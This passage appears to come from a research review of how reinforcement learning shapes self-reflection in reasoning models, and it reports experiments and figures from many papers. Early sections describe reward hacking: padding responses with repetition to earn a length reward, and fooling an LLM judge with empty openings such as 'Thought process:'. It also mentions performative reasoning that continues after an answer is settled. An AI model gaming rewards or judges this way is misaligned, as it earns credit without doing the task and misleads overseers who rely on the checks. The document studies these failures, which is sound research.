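In their example, the question is where a giraffe is in relation to a person. The model writes that the giraffe is not above the person, not below the person and so on, repeating itself until it reaches the token limit. The first few lines could be mistaken for a careful elimination of possibilities, but the model earns the reward for length without doing the reasoning that the reward was supposed to encourage.

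A model can also game the check on its final answer if another language model does the checking. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when one of their training runs collapsed. Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, saw each response beside a reference answer and decided whether the two matched. The model in training ended up writing responses of fewer than 30 tokens, often just an opening such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and the judge kept marking them as correct.

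They then tried ten such empty responses on other judges. On a set of questions from many subjects, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted "Thought process:" 67.0% of the time and GPT-4o 28.9%, compared with 3.4% for OpenAI's o1 and 0.5% for Claude 4. One specialised judge accepted a single blank space as the answer to 66.8% of MATH problems. When they added 20,000 opening sentences, labelled as wrong, to a judge's training data, its error rate on all ten responses fell close to zero.

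This is gaming in the full sense, because the model earned the reward for a correct answer without giving one. The gaming also shortened responses, so a drop in length that looks like efficiency can be as misleading as a rise. The openings contain no reflection, but Zhao and colleagues suggest testing whether phrases that signal reflection or self-verification can also make judges wrongly accept responses. If they can, a model trained with such a judge might learn to write "I have checked this" because the phrase is rewarded.

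DeepSeek-R1-Zero wasn't exposed to this problem in mathematics because a program checked its answers, but Ring-Zero's models became exposed to it when they reached the harder questions. Their high scores in competition mathematics make a collapse of this kind very unlikely, but a judge that was sometimes too lenient could still have reinforced some checks that verified nothing.

### Growth that earns its reward

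None of this shows that all growth in length is an artefact. A model that tries again after a failed attempt has to write more, and an outcome reward will rightly favour the longer response if the new attempt succeeds.

The second phase of the Countdown run fits this explanation better than it fits a length bias. GRPO's division by length favours short right answers, yet the right answers became longer after step 88, as the model began trying more combinations and solving more puzzles. The retries probably earned more reward by helping the model find solutions. In Liu and colleagues' comparison of GRPO and Dr. GRPO, responses also grew at first under both, so removing the division didn't remove all of the growth. The remaining growth could include ordinary working as well as checking, since they didn't measure how much of it was reflection.

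In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained three models with penalties of different strengths for long responses. In many of their comparisons, accuracy rose with length up to a point and then levelled off or fell. Qwen3-4B-Base's best score on the 2024 AIME was 24.7%, with responses of about 6,600 tokens. Without a penalty, it wrote more than 12,000 tokens and scored 19.5%. The penalties changed the rewards during training, so these results don't show the effect of simply cutting a long response short.

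They also sampled many responses to each problem and took the most common answer. As responses got longer, that answer was correct on more problems, even where the average accuracy of single responses had stopped improving. Individual responses had become more scattered, and more of them differed from the most common answer. The extra tokens helped the models, but they also made a single response more likely to depart from the right answer.

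## Whether reflection changes the answer

Tests of whether reflection affects the answer are better when they alter the reflection, or what comes before it, and record what changes. Comparing responses with and without reflection is the easiest test, but it can mislead badly because a model doesn't reflect at random.

### Four kinds of reflection

In February 2025, Liu and colleagues read responses that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had written before any reinforcement learning, and found four kinds of reflection. Some confirmed a right answer, and some corrected a wrong idea. Others replaced a right answer with a wrong one, as when the model changed x = 12 to x = 4. The rest were repetitive and didn't produce a usable answer. Liu and colleagues call only the last two kinds superficial, so the term doesn't cover checks that confirm a right answer.

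They also counted reflective phrases in responses from the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Across the temperatures they tried, most of the phrases were in wrong answers. They conclude that base models are prone to superficial reflection. The count only weakly supports this conclusion. With the same template, the model solved only 33% of MATH-500, so most phrases of any kind would probably appear in wrong answers.

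Liu and colleagues suggested that reinforcement learning turns superficial reflection into useful reflection. In March they examined the finished DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which reflects more often than its base model. They chose MATH questions on which it had reflected at least once in eight tries, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared the responses that contained reflection with those that didn't. The responses with reflection were no more accurate on nearly half of the questions.

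That is close to what chance would produce if reflection made no difference. But it also includes any ties, such as questions the model always gets right, where reflection cannot improve the answer.

Comparing responses to the same question keeps hard questions from making reflection look bad, but it can't correct for how each attempt was going. Suppose a model tries one question 100 times. In 80 attempts the working goes smoothly, the model never reflects, and 64 of the answers are right. In the other 20 it gets stuck, stops to reconsider, and gets 8 right. Only 2 of those 20 would have been right if it had pressed on, so reflection raised accuracy in these attempts from 10% to 40%. Yet the comparison shows 40% accuracy with reflection and 80% without it, which makes reflection appear to lower accuracy.

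### A million traces

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, made this kind of comparison on more than a million traces. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and sampled responses every 50 steps. All the models trained on mathematics. The smallest also trained separately on cryptic crossword clues and on Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars around a crowded grid to let one of them out.

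A trace counted as having a reasoning shift if it contained a cue, such as "wait" or "actually", and GPT-4o judged that the model then materially revised its plan. A check that only confirmed the earlier working didn't count. Shifts appeared in 6.31% of traces.

D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro define an "aha" moment more strictly, for a given problem at a given checkpoint. At every earlier checkpoint, the model must have nearly always failed the problem and rarely shifted on it. At the current one, responses with a shift must be more accurate than responses overall. With the thresholds they selected for the smallest model, fewer than 0.6% of pairs of mathematics problem and checkpoint qualified.

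With eight responses per problem, a single response can determine whether reflection appears to help. In one example, the task is to minimise 1/a + 1/b + 4/c + 16/d for positive numbers that add up to 1. The model gets infinity, rejects it, and switches to a standard inequality, which gives the correct answer, 64. This was the only one of the eight responses with a shift and the only correct one. It looks like a real "aha" moment, but one success in eight could also be luck. Another example suggests a scoring problem, since the answer printed for the response scored as correct is −1/27 and the right answer is 27.

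Most of the paper's conclusions rest on the broader category of shifts:

| Model and task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 2.65% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.22% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.32% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.50% | 28.2% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 5.04% | 28.2% | 45.7% |
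| DeepSeek-R1, mathematics | 4.96% | 20.4% | 54.3% |

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also combine the three tasks for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which gives 2.57% accuracy with a shift and 16.44% without. This gap is mostly an effect of the mixture. About 83% of the traces with a shift come from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solves. If shifts had made no difference within any of the three tasks, the combined gap would still have been about 11 of the 14 points.

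The gap on mathematics alone is better evidence. Some of it arises because hard problems prompt more shifts, and controlling for the problem reduced it from 18.4 points to 8.3. The remaining 8.3 points could reflect how each attempt was going, as in the example of the 100 attempts. The prompt makes this likely, because it includes an instruction to repeat the steps if the model spots an error. It also sets a limit of 750 tokens, so a model that starts again may run out of room. On crosswords, where shifted traces did better, the same control shrank the difference to about 3 points, which was no longer statistically significant.

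The paper also reports that shifts did not become more common during training. But these runs changed the models very little. Accuracy on mathematics rose from 31.0% to 35.0% in the smallest model, from 61.6% to 66.4% in Qwen2.5-7B, and from 40.2% to 48.4% in the Llama model. All three had also learned to follow instructions before GRPO, so they are poor stand-ins for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

The results for DeepSeek-R1 are even harder to trust. Even without a shift, it scored 54.3% on MATH-500, while DeepSeek reports 97.3%. The token limit in the prompt may be one reason. The researchers also gave the judge only the first 4,096 characters of each trace, so they may have missed many of the shifts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's correct responses in Liu and colleagues' test were longer than that on average. The paper also gives two different shift rates for DeepSeek-R1 on these problems, 0–0.25% in the text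 and 4.7–5.2% in the table that the text cites.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro describe shifts both as symptoms of unstable reasoning and as generally harmful to accuracy. Their data support the first description, at least for small models on mathematics. The second would require knowing how the same attempts would have ended without the shift.

### Asking for a second look

The same paper includes an experiment that does intervene. After the model had answered, the researchers queried it again with an added cue: "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." On mathematics, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy rose by 8.4 points. The gain was only 0.45 points on crosswords and close to zero on Rush Hour. The larger Qwen model also improved on mathematics, but the Llama model got worse. The paper's counts make it possible to work out how often each model corrected a wrong answer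 and how often it lost a right one:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.2% | 40.6% | 23% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1% | 61.1% | 34% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2% | 40.0% | 22% | 37% |

Qwen2.5-1.5B changed right answers to wrong ones at about the same rate as it corrected wrong ones. Its accuracy still rose because it started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. Only Qwen2.5-7B corrected wrong answers at a clearly higher rate than it changed right ones to wrong.

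The cue worked best when the model had been uncertain. The researchers measured uncertainty by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. In a larger set of responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B, the 20% with the highest entropy gained 15.4 points on mathematics, and the rest gained 5.8. Part of the difference arose because the uncertain responses were wrong more often and so had more room to improve.

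Because the researchers added the cue themselves, which responses received it didn't depend on how the attempt was going. The experiment therefore supports a causal claim about the effect of a second pass with a cue. It can't separate the effect of the cue from the effect of another chance to answer, because the researchers didn't run a second pass with a neutral sentence in place of the cue. The experiment also doesn't show that a "wait" the model writes on its own would have the same effect.

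### After the first answer

A reasoning trace often contains an answer long before it ends. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measures what the later text adds. Kang and colleagues collected 3,427 responses to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters. A language model marked every line that stated a candidate answer, and human readers who checked a sample of these extractions agreed with 94% of them. Kang and colleagues treat everything after the first candidate answer as reflection.

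Over 90% of these reflections left the answer unchanged. The share that corrected a wrong answer was mostly below 2%. The text after the first candidate answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

Comparing two answers within one trace avoids the problem of the 100 attempts, because the attempt is the same before and after. But it also excludes a lot of what people mean by reflection. If a model abandons a method halfway through and reaches the answer another way, Kang and colleagues count all of that as part of the first try. DeepSeek's algebra passage, in which the model restarts before reaching any solution in the printed lines, would probably fall outside their measure. This may help explain their finding that models reflect less on harder problems, since much of the reconsidering on those problems may happen before the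 model reaches a first answer.

Kang and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B without the later text, using a small detector to end its reasoning at the first candidate answer. Across five tests, this saved 29.9% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. They call the loss modest, but it means a quarter more wrong answers. On MATH-500, where accuracy fell from 97.4% to 94.4%, wrong answers more than doubled. The overall loss of 3.8 points is larger than the gain from reflection they had measured for any of the eight models, so some of it may have come from the detector cutting traces off before the model had reached an answer.

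One study compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. The 7-billion-parameter model's first answers became 7.7 points more accurate, while the contribution of later reflection grew by 0.1 points. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the increases were 4.6 and 0.3 points. Both models had already learned from reasoning traces, so the comparisons don't show the effect of zero RL, which applies reinforcement learning directly to a base model. The first answers could also have improved because the models got better at checking their work before reaching them.

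Imitating reflective traces had a similar effect. Kang and colleagues cut correct traces off after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, then fine-tuned two models on each version, using 28 million tokens each time. Models trained on the longest version scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and later corrections for 0.3. In another experiment, they varied the share of training problems whose trace included a successful correction from none to all. Changing this share had no consistent effect on accuracy or on how often the models corrected themselves.

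They suggest that the repeated solutions in a reflective trace show a model several ways to approach a problem. If so, priming Llama with reflective solutions, as Gandhi and colleagues did, could have helped it without teaching it to catch its errors. Countdown differs in one respect, though, because a player may have to reject many combinations before finding a first answer.

### Taking away the words

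Another approach is to stop a model from writing the words that introduce a reflection. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) describes NoWait, which blocks 15 words, including "wait", "alternatively" and "hmm". The list comes from the words that QwQ-32B used most often in 32 runs on the 2025 AIME. The paper reports shorter reasoning with acceptable performance, and Kou and colleagues summarise the loss in performance as small for models trained with reinforcement learning.

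*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) lowers the probability of "wait", "hmm", "hold on" and several other words in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B without forbidding them. Responses became about 1,000 tokens shorter, and accuracy barely changed at any of five levels of difficulty. Because the model is distilled, the result applies only indirectly to words that became more common during reinforcement learning.

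The same paper also reports the reverse experiment, in which inserting a single "wait" raised the probability of further ones about a hundredfold over the next 20 positions. One "wait" can therefore lead to others without any new mistake to notice, which may partly explain why chains such as "Wait, wait" appear in some models' traces.

These experiments show that a model can manage without particular words, but it could still be checking its work. Mistral-Small-24B did so without writing "wait" in Zeng and colleagues' example. To test whether a model needs to check its work, researchers would have to remove the check along with the words that introduce it.

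### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

If a model would give the same answer with no reasoning at all, then its reflections can't have contributed to that answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested for this by cutting traces short. They kept the first k tokens of a trace, made the model answer at once, and recorded the probability it gave to its original answer. They did this for every k and averaged the results:

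causal importance = average over k of JS(p_k, p_T)

p_k is the probability after k tokens, and p_T is the probability after the whole trace. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. Suppose the probability of the final answer stays at 10% for the first half of a trace and then jumps to 90%. Using natural logarithms, the divergence is about 0.37 in the first half and zero in the second, so the score is about 0.18.

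Yu and colleagues applied RLVR to instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models and a Llama model on 40 tasks, most of them outside mathematics. For Qwen2.5-3B, the score fell on 19 of the tasks, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. They interpret a score near zero to mean that the model had effectively chosen its answer before reasoning.

A trace can also score low when the model needed only the start of it. If the model works out the answer in the first tenth and spends the rest on reflections that confirm it, the score in the example drops to about 0.04, which makes the whole trace look unimportant.

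A second experiment addresses much of this doubt. Yu and colleagues trained the same model to answer without writing any reasoning. This version did about as well, and on average 5 points better, on tasks where the reasoning had scored low both on causal importance and on a separate test of whether another model could recover the answer from it. On the remaining tasks, the model trained to reason scored 18 points higher.

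So after training with the same kind of reward, a model's answers can depend on its reasoning for one task but not for another. The causal importance of the reasoning rose on Countdown, among other tasks, which fits the earlier evidence that trying and rejecting combinations is useful there. However, Yu and colleagues measured the importance of whole traces, which may come entirely from the ordinary calculations in them.

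### When the model has already settled

Researchers can also look for the moment when a model settles on an answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reasoning Theater* with two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They used probes, small classifiers that predict a model's final answer from its activations while it is still writing. They also forced the models to answer early and had another language model read the traces for signs of a decision.

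On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with many simple recall questions, the probes could often identify the final answer long before the reader could. The model was already confident but kept writing as if it were still working out the answer, which Boppana and colleagues call performative reasoning. Stopping a response once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and up to 30% on the harder GPQA Diamond, with similar accuracy.

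Backtracking and "aha" moments occurred almost only in responses where the probes detected a large change in the answer the model favoured. Boppana and colleagues take this as evidence that these passages reflect real uncertainty. The finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that DeepSeek-R1 writes "wait" purely as a matter of style.

Their finding doesn't contradict that of Kang and colleagues, who count every repetition of an earlier answer as a reflection. A trace can contain one change of answer and many routine confirmations. Finding backtracking and a change in the model's preferred answer in the same response doesn't establish that one caused the other. The backtracking might change the preference, the preference might change first and prompt the backtracking, or a difficult question might produce both. DeepSeek-R1 was trained on examples of long reasoning before its main reinforcement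 learning, so the result may not hold for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

### Planting an error

The best evidence that reinforcement learning can make "wait" more meaningful comes from a test by Kou and colleagues. For each problem, they prepared the opening steps of a correct solution and a copy with one arithmetic error. They had OLMo-3 continue both and recorded whether a revision marker appeared within the next two sentences. The two versions differ only in the error, so it must be the cause of any systematic difference between the continuations.

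A "wait" after the error is a hit, and a "wait" after the correct steps is a false alarm. Both numbers matter. A model that wrote "wait" after every step would catch every error, and the word would carry no information. The results for "wait" before and after the released zero-RL training were:

| | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 base | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 | 0.46 |
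| After zero RL | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 | 0.01 |

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which separates how well an alarm tells two situations apart from how readily it goes off:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. A higher d′ means "wait" separates wrong steps from right ones more reliably. A lower c means the model writes "wait" more readily, whether the step is right or wrong.

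During training, the model became more likely to write "wait", and the word became a better signal of error. If only the first had changed, with d′ still at 0.77, a hit rate of 73.7% would have come with false alarms after about 44% of correct solutions. The actual false-alarm rate was 25.4%. Kou and colleagues had instead predicted that the word would lose its connection with errors as it became more common.

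Even so, most uses of "wait" may be false alarms. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 steps contain an error, and apply the test's rates to each step. Before training, the model would write "wait" after about 24 wrong steps and 189 right ones. After training, it would do so after about 37 wrong steps and 241 right ones. It would catch many more errors, but only about one "wait" in eight would follow an error. Writing "wait" can therefore be useful for catching errors even if reflections overwhelmingly confirm the earlier answer, as Kang and colleagues found.

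In the check-and-retry formula, the benefit of checking is proportional to how much more often a model rejects wrong answers than right ones. If every "wait" led to a rejection, that gap would have grown from 27 to 48 percentage points. But OLMo-3 can write "wait" and then continue with the wrong number, and Kou and colleagues didn't record whether it fixed the error. They also planted only arithmetic mistakes, which may be easier for the model to notice than its own misreading of the question.

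Reinforcement learning did not produce the improvement in every OLMo-3 model. In the zero-RL run, d′ for all revision markers together rose from 0.57 to 1.09. When training began from a version already fine-tuned on reasoning traces, d′ rose from 0.82 to 1.02 in the 7-billion-parameter model but fell from 0.97 to 0.86 in the 32-billion-parameter one.

### Which designs support a causal claim

An experiment can show that reflection changed an answer only if it changes the reflection and leaves the rest of the attempt alone. Stopping a trace at its first answer comes closest. It supports the claim that later text improves accuracy in Qwen3-8B, subject to the detector's mistakes, but that model learned its long reasoning by distillation. In the small Qwen and Llama models, the added cue shows that a second pass can help or hurt, but the experiment can't separate reconsidering an answer from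 trying the problem again. The word bans support conclusions only about vocabulary. In OLMo-3, the planted errors show that mistakes lead to a "wait", but not whether the "wait" leads to a better answer.

Evidence that reinforcement learning made rejection itself more useful comes mainly from narrow tasks, such as the multiplication problems that Zhao, Zhang and colleagues used.

Liu and colleagues' comparison of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses with and without reflection shows only a correlation. A stronger test would cut the model's traces just before a reflection and sample many continuations from each cut, letting the model reflect in half of them and making it continue without reflecting in the other half. Both halves would then start from the same reasoning, including any mistakes. Having DeepSeek-V3-Base continue the same traces would help show whether reinforcement learning made the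 reflections better at correcting answers. The experiment is feasible because Liu and colleagues have already run both models on their own machines.
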